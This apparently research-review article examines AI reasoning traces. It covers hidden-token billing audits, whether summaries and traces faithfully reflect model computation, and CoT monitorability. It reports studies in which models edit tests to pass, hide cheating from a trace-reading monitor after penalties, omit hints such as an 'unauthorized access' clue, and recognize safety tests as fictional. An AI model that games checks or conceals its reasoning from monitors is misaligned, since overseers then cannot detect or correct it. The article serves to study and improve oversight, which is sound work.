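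A provider could cheat by reporting tokens that the model never produced, adding useless tokens to the trace, or letting the model ramble. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) uses the term "token inflation" for increasing the number of hidden tokens to raise the bill without necessarily improving the answer, and points out that some inflation could happen even if the provider published its traces. It's also hard to say where inflation begins. A model that checks its work three times may be wasting the customer's money or doing what the customer wants.

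The recovery study offers slight reassurance. If a provider had been inventing many tokens, the recovered traces should have been much shorter than the billed counts, and mostly they weren't. But Panfilov and colleagues used the reported counts to check the traces and assumed those counts were accurate, so they didn't test whether the bill was correct. The trace lengths and the billed counts also both came from the providers' own counters. Even if the lengths match, that doesn't show the tokens were useful.

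Researchers have proposed ways to audit the count without revealing the trace. *CoIn* (2025) relies on a trusted third party. The provider turns each hidden token into a numerical fingerprint and combines the fingerprints in a hash tree. A hash is a short code calculated from some data, and it changes if the data changes. The tree joins the codes in pairs, calculates a new code from each pair, and repeats this until one code remains:

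$$h_{\text{parent}} = H(h_{\text{left}}, h_{\text{right}})$$

Once the provider has committed to the final code, it can't replace any tokens without changing that code. The auditor can also check a sample of tokens without seeing the rest. In a standard hash tree with 8,192 tokens, for example, checking one token takes only 13 other codes, because $2^{13} = 8192$.

The tree doesn't show whether the tokens are real reasoning, since a provider could build one from nonsense. CoIn therefore also compares the fingerprints to check whether the hidden text is relevant to the task. In its experiments, CoIn's best success rate at detecting inflated counts was 94.7%. The method needs the cooperation of the provider it is meant to check.

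*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens* instead estimates how long the reasoning should have been, so that an auditor can compare the estimate with the bill. This requires less from the provider, but reasoning length varies so much that the auditor can probably catch only large discrepancies. According to *Token Inflation* (2026), a provider could also inflate the estimate by rewriting its answers or corrupting the data used to train the estimator.

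*Token Inflation* argues that these audits share a "proxy gap", meaning that the evidence they examine doesn't establish what the auditor wants to know. A hash tree shows that the provider has committed to certain tokens, and an estimate shows that a count is plausible, but neither shows that the model did the computation. A stronger guarantee would require tying the reported count to independent evidence of that computation, which customers don't currently get.

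### Two places for error

The recovered traces also let Panfilov and colleagues compare some summaries with the reasoning they were supposed to describe. This wasn't their aim, but they noticed a "considerable number" of unfaithful summaries. They didn't give a rate, so the finding doesn't show that most summaries are wrong.

The paper's clearest example is a geometry problem from the 2025 AIME about the smallest possible sum of distances from a point to the corners of a pentagon. The summary of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning starts with the law of cosines and works methodically through the triangles. In the recovered trace, the model first states that this is a known AIME problem with the answer 60, which is correct. It then begins the geometry but keeps breaking off to try to remember the published solution. Someone who read only the summary would think the model had derived the answer, while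 the trace suggests it had seen the problem before.

Some recovered GPT traces are also hard to read. One from GPT-5 includes phrases like "We need need comply". Summarizing text like this in fluent English requires guessing at some of the meaning, and readers of the summary won't know that any guessing took place.

Even a perfect summary can mislead, because the trace may not accurately reflect the computation that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats the link from the computation to the trace as separate from the link between the trace and a reader's verdict. Evidence for one link doesn't establish the other. A summary adds another link between the trace and the reader, which also needs its own evidence.

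Omissions in the summary compound omissions in the trace. Suppose a factor influenced an answer, the trace mentions it with probability $f$, and the summary keeps that mention with probability $s$. The user then reads about the factor with probability $fs$. If $f$ and $s$ were both 0.8, the user would learn about it only 64% of the time. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows $s$ for commercial summaries.

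### Whether displayed reasoning helps people catch errors

One argument for showing any reasoning is that people can use it to spot bad answers, but a fluent explanation could also make a wrong answer more convincing. Few controlled studies have tested these effects, and none seems to compare a commercial model's summaries with its full traces.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed people chains of reasoning with deliberately inserted errors, then asked them to detect the errors and rate their agreement and trust on scales from 1 to 7. Participants who agreed with the model and trusted it more were less likely to notice the errors. The researchers concluded that trust mainly reflected whether people agreed with the model's verdict rather than the quality of its reasoning. Careless clicking doesn't seem to explain this, since detection rates were stable when the researchers excluded very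 fast responses.

These correlations don't prove that trust made people miss errors. People who missed an error may have seen no reason to distrust the model. Either way, many readers reported high trust in reasoning whose flaws they hadn't noticed, which is a problem for anyone who expects users to act as a safety check.

People were also poor at noticing missing steps. The researchers suggest that readers may fill such gaps themselves, as people do in everyday arguments that leave a premise unstated. This is especially worrying for summaries, because they leave things out by design. If the model went wrong in the missing step, a reader may supply a correct one without realizing it.

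A better test would show people a mix of right and wrong answers, randomly assigning each person to see the answers alone, with a summary, or with the full trace. It would mainly measure how often each group accepted wrong answers, but also how often it rejected right ones, because a display that makes people distrust every answer isn't useful either. The full trace contains more of the evidence but might not give the best results, because it can run to thousands of words, and a user who gives up halfway may do worse than one who reads a good summary.

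## Whether the written reasoning matches the computation

Faithfulness is the degree to which a reasoning trace reports what caused the answer, but tests of faithfulness measure different things. Some check whether a different trace would have led to a different answer. Others check whether the trace mentions what influenced the answer. A person who only reads the trace can judge neither of these, only whether the reasoning seems sensible, which is a separate property.

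A trace can do well on one of these and badly on another. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that has to diagnose a patient from lab results in unfamiliar units. The model converts the units in its trace and couldn't reach the diagnosis otherwise. It can then take the patient's age into account in a single step, without writing about it. The answer depends on the trace, which reads well but leaves out a factor in the diagnosis. Conversely, on an easy question, a model might write an accurate sentence about why Paris is the capital of France when it would have answered "Paris" without that sentence.

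The two problems don't reliably occur together. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models that leaned strongly toward an answer from the start mostly gave the same answer with or without a trace. Unfaithful traces were more common when the initial leaning was weak.

The text of a reasoning trace can be a poor guide to the decision that follows. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), researchers took traces in which the model Gemma 27B was deciding whether to be honest or to deceive, cut them off just before the decision, and had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, predict the decision. Gemini was right about 97% of the time when Gemma went on to be honest, but only about 53% of the time when Gemma went on to deceive, barely better than chance. Half the traces led to honesty, so Gemini's predictions of honesty were right only about two times in three.

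Researchers often overlook these distinctions. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used reasoning traces also treated them as a way of interpreting the model. Among medical AI papers, 16 of 42 did.

### Changing the trace to see whether the answer changes

If an answer depends on its trace, damaging the trace should change the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) built several tests on this idea in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their 175-billion-parameter model came before today's reasoning models, so it wrote out its working only because the prompt told it to think step by step. The researchers collected 100 traces for each question in eight multiple-choice benchmarks, and the traces averaged about four sentences.

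Truncation is a simple way to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. Researchers cut a trace after its first sentence, ask the model for its answer, and repeat this after each later sentence. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence, the rest of the trace made no difference to that answer.

The researchers also put a mistake into one sentence of a trace and let the model continue from there. In one question, 30% of an imaginary people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model originally multiplied the two and got the correct answer, 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20%. The model was clearly using what the trace contained, because it carried on with the wrong number and reached 6%. It found that this wasn't one of the options and picked 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%.

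The table gives results for five of the eight tests. A truncation score of 0.44 means roughly that cutting the trace at a random point changes the answer 44% of the time.

| Test | Truncation score | Corruption score | Correct without a trace | Correct with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
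| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model's answers depended little on its trace for easy science questions and heavily for algebra. A trace can also affect answers without improving accuracy much. On LogiQA, cutting the trace changed the answer fairly often, though writing the trace raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

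Lanham and colleagues also tested two ways a trace could help without its visible content mattering. The extra tokens might give the model more room to compute, but accuracy didn't rise when they replaced the trace with rows of dots. The model might also be hiding information in its choice of words, but performance stayed about the same when another model paraphrased the trace. These results are evidence against both explanations for that model. They are weaker evidence about later models with extensive training in reasoning, and the 2023 model had probably never learned to use a row of dots. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) still treats it as an open question how much of the benefit comes from the text, the added computation, or the hidden states that the text helps to organize.

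The study's best-known finding was that larger, more capable models relied less on their written reasoning for most tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* re-examined that result and questioned whether the measure captures faithfulness or just how good a model is at the task, since a model that can solve a problem without writing out the steps needs them less.

Corruption tests have another weakness, which matters more for recent models. A model that corrects the mistake will give its original answer, and the test will count this as ignoring the trace even though the model used the trace to find the mistake. A changed answer can also mislead, since the damaged text may just have confused the model. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) addresses this second problem by making changes that should produce one particular new answer and counting only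 the cases in which the model gives it. In the television example, that would mean offering 6% as an option and checking whether the model chose it.

### Planting a hint

Even if an answer depends on the trace, something else may have influenced both. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, looked for this by changing the prompt and not the trace. In one version, the answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), biases like this shifted the models' answers significantly but did not appear in the traces.

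In April 2025, Anthropic applied the same idea to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers asked a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to a particular option. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the model acknowledged using it in the trace. Some hints were innocuous, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored (A), or fake metadata that listed the answer. Others were more troubling, including one that said the model had gained unauthorized access to the system, gave the answer, and left the model to decide whether to use it.

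The basic score is a simple fraction. If a hint changes 200 answers and 50 of the traces mention it, the score is 50/200, or 25%. But models answer partly at random, so some of those 200 answers might have changed anyway. Anthropic's correction estimates how many by looking at changes to options that the hint didn't point to:

$$F = \frac{m}{h - \dfrac{o}{n-2}}$$

Here $h$ is the number of answers that changed to the hinted option, $m$ is the number of those whose trace mentioned the hint, $o$ is the number that changed to some other option, and $n$ is the number of options. Suppose $n = 4$, $h = 200$, $m = 50$ and $o = 40$. Two options were neither the original answer nor the hinted one, so the 40 accidental changes average 20 per option. About 20 of the 200 changes to the hinted option were therefore probably accidental too, and the corrected score is 50/180, or about 28%.

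This assumes that accidental changes are spread evenly over the options, which isn't always true. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, raised the problem in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). A model that gets a question wrong once may well get it right on a second try. If the hint points to the right answer, the model then appears to have used the hint without mentioning it.

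Averaged over all hint types, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average than those that admitted it, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space. In one example, Claude originally answered D, switched to C when the metadata pointed to it, and never mentioned the metadata.

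One objection is that leaving something out isn't the same as misreporting it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, argues that Turpin and colleagues refuted only the naive picture in which the question affects the answer solely through the trace, and didn't show that traces are fiction. The objection seems right as a matter of definition, but someone who reads a trace to find out why a model gave its answer will still be misled if the trace gives medical reasons for C and the real reason was a line of metadata.

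The limitations Anthropic lists do more to weaken the general conclusion. The scenarios were contrived, Anthropic tested only two developers' models, and the models could use the hints without writing anything down.

### Contradictions that nobody planted

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of ordinary questions without hints. In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. On the first question, the model reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and answered no. On the second, it argued that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents, and answered no again. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and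 to the second in 126 of 200.

Each trace would seem sound on its own, but together they suggest that the model was biased toward "no" and chose its arguments to reach that answer. In other pairs, a model gave inconsistent facts, such as different release dates for the same film.

The researchers gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions and collected 10 responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model favored yes or no by at least 5 points on that type of question, and it did worse on the question whose correct answer was the opposite of the one it favored.

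| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

Reasoning models were much more faithful, though ability doesn't fully explain the differences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking was about as accurate as its predecessor but had four times the rate of unfaithful pairs. With a reasoning budget of 64,000 tokens instead of 1,024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly less faithful, because it sometimes invented reasons for an answer where it had declined to answer with the smaller budget.

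Claude's 0.04% and the figure from the hint experiment have different denominators, so comparing them doesn't show that the problem disappears in normal use. Anthropic counted only cases in which the hint had changed the answer, so every case had an influence that could have appeared in the trace. Arcuschin and colleagues divided by all their pairs, and in most of those the model had no contradiction to justify. Their test also misses any hidden influence that pushes both answers in a consistent direction. They describe what they measured as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

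They also acknowledge that changing the wording of a question may change which facts the model recalls, so a faithful trace based on different facts could reach a different answer. They think rationalization fits better, partly because models sometimes kept the same facts for one version of a question but altered them for the other. However, they don't claim to have established the direction of causation.

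These questions are more natural than planted hints, but they're still test questions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) started from prompts that people had sent to chatbots and ran them on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with its reasoning switched on. The researchers checked the model's explanations by changing details of the prompt and seeing whether its behavior changed as the explanations implied. In one case the model picked the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* and its trace gave the reason that the show was "a big hit", which the researchers classed as unfaithful. Many other traces gave no false reason but would not have allowed a reader to predict what the model did next.

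### When the model can't do without the trace

Anthropic's hints were easy to use. A model can read "the answer is (A)" and choose (A) without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. METR argued that this makes the experiment a poor proxy for the behavior people worry about, such as planning sabotage, which probably takes a lot of reasoning.

To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a fake software log that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin sentence plus 4,002. The researchers measured how often a model could decode each clue without a reasoning trace, and classified a clue as requiring a trace if the model's chance of decoding it without one was 1% or less. They attached the clues to mathematics problems that had whole-number answers and that the model had failed in all ten attempts. Guessing was impractical, so a correct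 answer almost certainly came from the clue.

METR's researchers examined 21,272 runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B in which the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning. They found only three where the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue, and they weren't sure about those.

This result depends on a looser definition of faithfulness. METR passed a trace if it contained every major step of the reasoning or acknowledged the clue. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model claims the numbers came from a dream but then multiplies 8 by 2 and adds 7. That trace passes METR's test but fails Anthropic's stricter one, which requires the model to admit using the clue. By Anthropic's standard, the models weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR also used a rather unnatural prompt that pushed the models to use the clues, because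 Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ignored them otherwise.

A monitor may be able to tell that a model used a clue even if the model doesn't admit it. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the mathematics problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the model being monitored had really solved the problem. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. Even when the clues were so easy that the model didn't need a trace to use them, o3 identified 99% of the runs that used one.

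These figures are impressive, but when the behavior is rare, most of a monitor's flags can still be false alarms. Suppose a model uses a clue in one run in a thousand. In a million runs, this monitor would catch 993 of the 1,000 and wrongly flag about 38,000 others, so roughly one flag in 39 would be correct. The setup also probably made detection easier than it would often be in practice. When a model gives the right answer to a problem it plainly hasn't solved, an attentive reader can tell that something is wrong without knowing what the clue was.

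OpenAI reached a similar conclusion with a broader set of tests. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), it reported that models with longer traces were easier to monitor, and that reading the trace worked far better than watching only the model's actions and answers. But monitors did very badly on a test called Scruples, which looks for reasoning aimed at pleasing the user.

Anthropic had found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, which seems to conflict with the argument from difficulty. The explanation may be that a hint can be easy to use even when the question is hard. The argument applies only when the model needs to write in order to use the hint, and a hard question doesn't guarantee that.

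Bürger and colleagues tested this directly in October 2026. They looked for questions that a model almost never got right without a trace, with a cutoff of 1%, and then checked whether individual facts in the prompt influenced the answer. To measure an influence they asked each question many times with the fact present and many times with it absent. If the model gives the target answer with probability $p_1$ when the fact is present and $p_0$ when it's absent, then

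$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

is the smallest share of those answers, among the ones given with the fact present, that the fact must have influenced. Suppose a model makes the correct diagnosis 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't. Then $R$ is 0.2, so the patient's sex influenced at least a fifth of the correct diagnoses. If only 2% of the traces credit it, they report at most a tenth of what they should.

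This method handles chance better than the correction in the hint experiment, because it measures how often the model would reach the answer anyway and doesn't have to assume that accidents are evenly spread. But it can't show whether the model needed the fact in any single trace, since the model might have reached that particular correct diagnosis without it.

In a hard medical task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers for which the trace was necessary, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never credited either. The models came from the open-weight Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. The researchers counted only facts that changed the answer rate by more than 8 percentage points, and they had to assume that an influence of that size is important enough for a trace to mention. Someone could reasonably dispute this, since a doctor's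 notes don't always say that the patient's sex made a diagnosis more likely.

Even so, the study limits the argument from difficulty. A model may need its trace for one part of a task while doing another part without writing it down. Bürger and colleagues still expect monitoring to work when the suspicious part takes many consecutive steps to work out, which is close to what METR tested. Planning sabotage might well take that many steps, but a bias against an applicant or a wish to please the user probably doesn't, because a model can act on either without planning.

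### Reading the answer before the trace reaches it

In all of these tests, researchers infer what happened inside a model from its inputs and outputs. Researchers who have the weights can also look at the activations, the numbers the model computes as it runs.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through the reasoning trace. For comparison, they interrupted the model to make it answer immediately, and separately asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the partial trace showed that the model had settled on an answer. If a probe can already predict the final answer but Gemini can't find it in the text, the trace isn't revealing what the model has settled on.

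On MMLU, where many questions mainly require recall, the probes could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer from near the start of the trace, long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all the methods started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace, so a score near zero means they rose at about the same rate. The score for R1 was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The larger gpt-oss model's scores were 0.435 and 0.227, so its traces lagged behind its activations on the hard questions too, though less than on MMLU.

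Boppana and colleagues call this early-settled reasoning "performative". That word may be too strong for some of it, because a model that was really checking an easy answer, and confirmed it, would produce the same result in this test. Still, the extra text rarely changed anything, since stopping once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with about the same accuracy. The researchers also found that backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost entirely in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot. Those passages seem to reflect real uncertainty, although the shift didn't reliably happen at the same point in the text as the backtracking or realization.

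An answer may be partly settled before the trace even begins. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) sets out a simple way to check. The researchers record the activations at the last token of the prompt, average them separately for questions where the model ends up saying yes and where it ends up saying no, and subtract one average from the other:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

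For a new question, they measure how closely the activations point in the direction $w$. If this measurement separates the questions the model will answer yes from those it will answer no, the activations contained information about the answer before the model wrote any reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues also probed for the biases behind their contradictory pairs and found that the activations partly encoded them before the reasoning started.

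Probes like these look only for an answer that the researchers chose in advance. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published a method that can turn up things nobody was looking for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into the words they would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers estimate how a small change in the activations $h_\ell$ affects the final layer, averaging over many positions in 1,000 texts. This gives a matrix $J_\ell$. To read a particular set of activations, they apply that matrix and then the model's usual last step, $W_U$, which turns activations into a score for every token:

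$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The averaging picks out concepts that the model could talk about, even if it never does in this conversation. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it output only the count. The lens showed "halfway" and "done" inside the model, which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output, along with words related to introspection. In some safety tests the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests the model had recognized the scenario as a test. Removing those representations sometimes led to harmful behavior that hadn't appeared before.

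The J-space is the part of the activations that the lens can read. Anthropic reports that when researchers suppressed it, the model could still write fluently and recall simple facts but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. So the model relies on the J-space for some of its complex reasoning, and part of that reasoning never appears in the text.

This is good evidence that a written record of a model's reasoning will be incomplete. It doesn't show how often reasoning traces are misleading, since that would require comparing the J-space with the trace across many tasks and deciding which omissions mattered. The lens works with single tokens, so it can miss concepts that take several, and its readings from roughly the first third of the model's layers are mostly noise.

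*Would this change your answer?* found that interpretability tools, which examine a model's internals, did not help people tell accurate explanations from inaccurate ones, with or without a reasoning trace.

### Which results hold for newer models

The finding that models omit hints has held up in repeated tests, but the percentages have not. *Lie to Me* (2026) ran the hint test on open-weight reasoning models and scored the same traces in two ways. Claude Sonnet, acting as the judge, rated 69.7% of them faithful, while an automatic pipeline that combined text matching with another model rated 82.6% faithful. The gap was largest for hints in which the user suggests an answer. The models ranked in about the same order under both methods, so the test seems better for comparing models than for measuring how faithful any one of them is.

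Anthropic's faithfulness figure for R1 now looks doubtful. A 2026 replication found that R1 followed incorrect hints far less often than Anthropic had reported, and that a recent judge model rated its traces as much more faithful. A judge model from around the time of the original experiment gave a score close to Anthropic's. Nobody has correct labels to check the scores against, so it isn't clear which judge is more accurate. All 30 models in the replication still followed incorrect hints some of the time, although newer Claude models did so less than the ones in the original experiment.

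*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the trace with the visible answer, which the 2025 experiment didn't do separately. It found that open-weight models often acknowledged a hint in the trace but not in the answer, and almost never the reverse. Even an incomplete trace can therefore tell users about a hint that the answer leaves out.

The evidence for the other conclusions is less complete. Arcuschin and colleagues had a stronger model recheck their labels for three of the models, and the labels matched 99.3% of the time, but this only confirms the original results. Nobody seems to have published contradiction rates for the current generation of models. METR's near-perfect results come from three models released in 2025. Bürger and colleagues tested newer models, but on different tasks. OpenAI released some of its monitoring tests, and other developers have started to use them.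 According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam did about as well as GLM-5.3-Flash, another recent model, at revealing the steps it took to complete a task. The early-answer results from *Reasoning Theater* are for R1 and gpt-oss, and outsiders can't repeat them on closed models without access to the activations.

The hint test is also hardest to repeat on closed models. For the latest Claude, GPT and Gemini models, outside researchers can usually score only a summary of the reasoning. Some of the newest GPT models follow incorrect hints fairly often, and their summaries rarely mention the hints. The model may have left the hint out of its trace, or the summarizer may have dropped it.

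## How grading and being read change what the trace says

What a model writes in its trace depends partly on how the developer scored its earlier traces. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the text of the better attempts more likely. The grader can be a program that runs tests or another language model that reads the work. Yan and Hewitt (2026) use a common version of this in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, comparing each attempt with the average of its group:

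$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ and $G$ is the number of attempts. Training makes the tokens in attempt $i$ more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it's negative. The trace is part of the attempt, so training changes the trace even if the grade depends only on the answer.

Reasoning traces may be readable because language models learn from human writing, as Baker, Huizinga and colleagues point out in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. The reasoning that best leads to a right answer is therefore probably in human language too, and training then strengthens it.

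A grader that reads the trace rewards traces that look good. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a programming task. One fails, one solves the problem properly, one writes out a plan to cheat and then cheats, and one cheats without mentioning it. A grader that checks only the result passes both cheats, so the rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and each successful attempt is 0.25 above the average. If the grader also reads the traces and fails any attempt that mentions cheating, the rewards become 0, 1, 0 and 1. The proper solution and the unmentioned cheat are now each 0.5 above the average, so training strengthens both twice as much as before.

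OpenAI said it hid o1's reasoning partly to avoid this kind of pressure. But the developer's own graders can still see a hidden trace if the training software passes it to them. Users can also affect a trace they never see. If they choose between answers after reading summaries of the reasoning, and the developer trains on their choices, training favors reasoning whose summaries appeal to them. Baker and colleagues note that rules the developer applies only to answers can spread to the trace too, because the same weights produce both.

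### OpenAI's March 2025 experiment

OpenAI had a good reason to try using GPT-4o to grade traces, because GPT-4o had been good at detecting cheating when it read them. While training a model in the same class as o1 and o3-mini, OpenAI had GPT-4o watch for cheating on programming tasks. Two cheats spread to nearly all the tasks before staff fixed the bugs that allowed them. GPT-4o caught 95% of the instances of these cheats when it could read the traces, but 60% when it could see only the model's actions and final output.

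In a separate experiment reported in March 2025, OpenAI tried this on a less advanced model. The model received small codebases in which some tests failed, and earned a reward if it made every test pass. It was told not to edit the tests, but it was able to. The researchers could easily identify cheating by undoing any changes to the tests and checking whether the code still passed. They trained one version of the model only to pass the tests, and another to also avoid setting off a GPT-4o monitor that read the model's traces but not its actions.

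The unpenalized model cheated more as training went on, but it wrote about cheating so openly that the monitor eventually caught almost every case. The penalized model cheated less and produced more genuine solutions, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the penalty had stopped the cheating.

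The penalty helped early in training, when the penalized model wrote more genuine solutions and cheated no more than the unpenalized one. In principle, a developer could stop training at that point. But the researchers could tell when the traces stopped revealing the cheating only because they had chosen tasks where they could detect it without the traces. Real training includes many tasks that have no such check.

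Baker and colleagues also tried using the monitor as a filter, which rejected flagged answers and let the model try again, up to 32 times. Midway through training, the unpenalized model often couldn't produce an answer the filter accepted, but it seldom got a cheat through. The penalized model got many more through. Filtering takes extra computation every time someone uses the model, but it doesn't teach the model to write cleaner traces.

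The cheats in this experiment were simple, and the penalized model escaped detection only because the monitor couldn't see its actions. More complicated cheating may require written reasoning. OpenAI still strongly recommended that developers leave the traces of their most advanced models alone. It called the performance they might lose by doing so a "monitorability tax".

### Measuring how much a trace reveals

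Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace can predict or detect a given behavior. Researchers often measure it by multiplying two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

TPR is the share of bad cases the monitor flags, and TNR is the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags by coin toss scores 0.25.

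In December 2025, OpenAI published a set of evaluations with 13 tests in 24 environments. Some are variations on the hint test. In others, the monitor has to identify which steps the model took on a problem with only a few possible solutions, which experts have listed. In the rest, the monitor has to predict something about the result, such as whether the model cheated.

OpenAI applied these tests to two of its largest reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. The company acknowledged that two runs are a small sample and that much larger runs might still reduce monitorability. It also found that a small model reasoning at length could roughly match a large model reasoning briefly and was easier to monitor, though it needed more computation. Asking the model follow-up questions, with its original trace still in context, also improved monitoring.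 The improvement was greater when the monitor could read the follow-up trace as well as the reply, which suggests that the replies revealed less than the traces.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a more direct measure in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). A language model rates whether a person could follow the trace and whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the final answer. Several advanced models scored well. Emmons and colleagues recommend using the measure to track ordinary behavior, alongside separate tests of models that are trying to evade a monitor.

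### When the grader sees only the answer

Training a model on its answers changes its traces even when graders never see them. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and rewarded them only for correct answers in the right format. Monitorability usually rose quickly, then leveled off or fell. With mathematics training, the average score rose 0.11 within the first 300 steps, then fell 0.04 from that peak. Because a peak is partly luck, comparing later scores with it slightly exaggerates the slowdown.

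Monitorability depended on the training material and didn't reliably improve with performance. Tasks that require a model to follow detailed instructions helped most. With 600 steps of these tasks after other training, the larger model's best score was 0.64, compared with 0.54 without them. Xiong and colleagues attribute such gains mainly to more uniform responses and closer attention to the prompt, not to the models relying more on their traces.

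*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examines that reliance across 40 reasoning tasks. Training on answers reduced the trace's influence on the answer in 19 tasks and made the answer harder for another model to recover from the trace in 17. The researchers think this happens because models can solve many of these tasks without writing out any reasoning, so training can improve their accuracy without shaping their traces. Both measures improved on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

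All of this assumes that the grader rewards the right answers. Yan and Hewitt tested what happens when it doesn't, using three open-weight models and rewards that contradicted the instructions. The grader had no access to the traces. In one task, the instructions set a maximum length, but the grader rewarded only answers that exceeded it. In another, the model had to score two responses that people liked equally, and got a higher reward for favoring the one from Google's Gemini. The last task rewarded code that passed some of its tests but not all.

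On average, the models trained on these rewards did the wrong thing 87% of the time, compared with 5% for models trained on correct rewards. A monitor that read the instructions and the trace flagged only 18% of the wrong behavior. On the length task, the traces were mostly about how to stay within the limit, but the answers could run to three times the limit. A stronger monitor did somewhat better on the length and code tasks but no better on the Gemini task, because the traces for that task rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response.

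OpenAI's unpenalized model also learned from a flawed reward, yet its traces revealed its cheating almost every time. The kind of cheating may explain the difference. A model has to find a test file and decide what to change before editing it, but it can write too much or favor Gemini out of habit. Yan and Hewitt's rewards also favored the wrong behavior on every task, so the models never had to work out when to misbehave.

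One proposed remedy is to have another model compare attempts that earned high and low rewards and guess what behavior is being rewarded. The developer then restarts training with this description in the prompt for half the attempts, but trains the model to produce the successful ones without it. The real objective often appeared explicitly in the new traces, and the monitor caught 85% of the wrong behavior instead of 18%. The method is better at exposing a bad reward than at fixing its effects, since the models still misbehaved 79% of the time. The monitor also raised more false alarms about correctly trained models.

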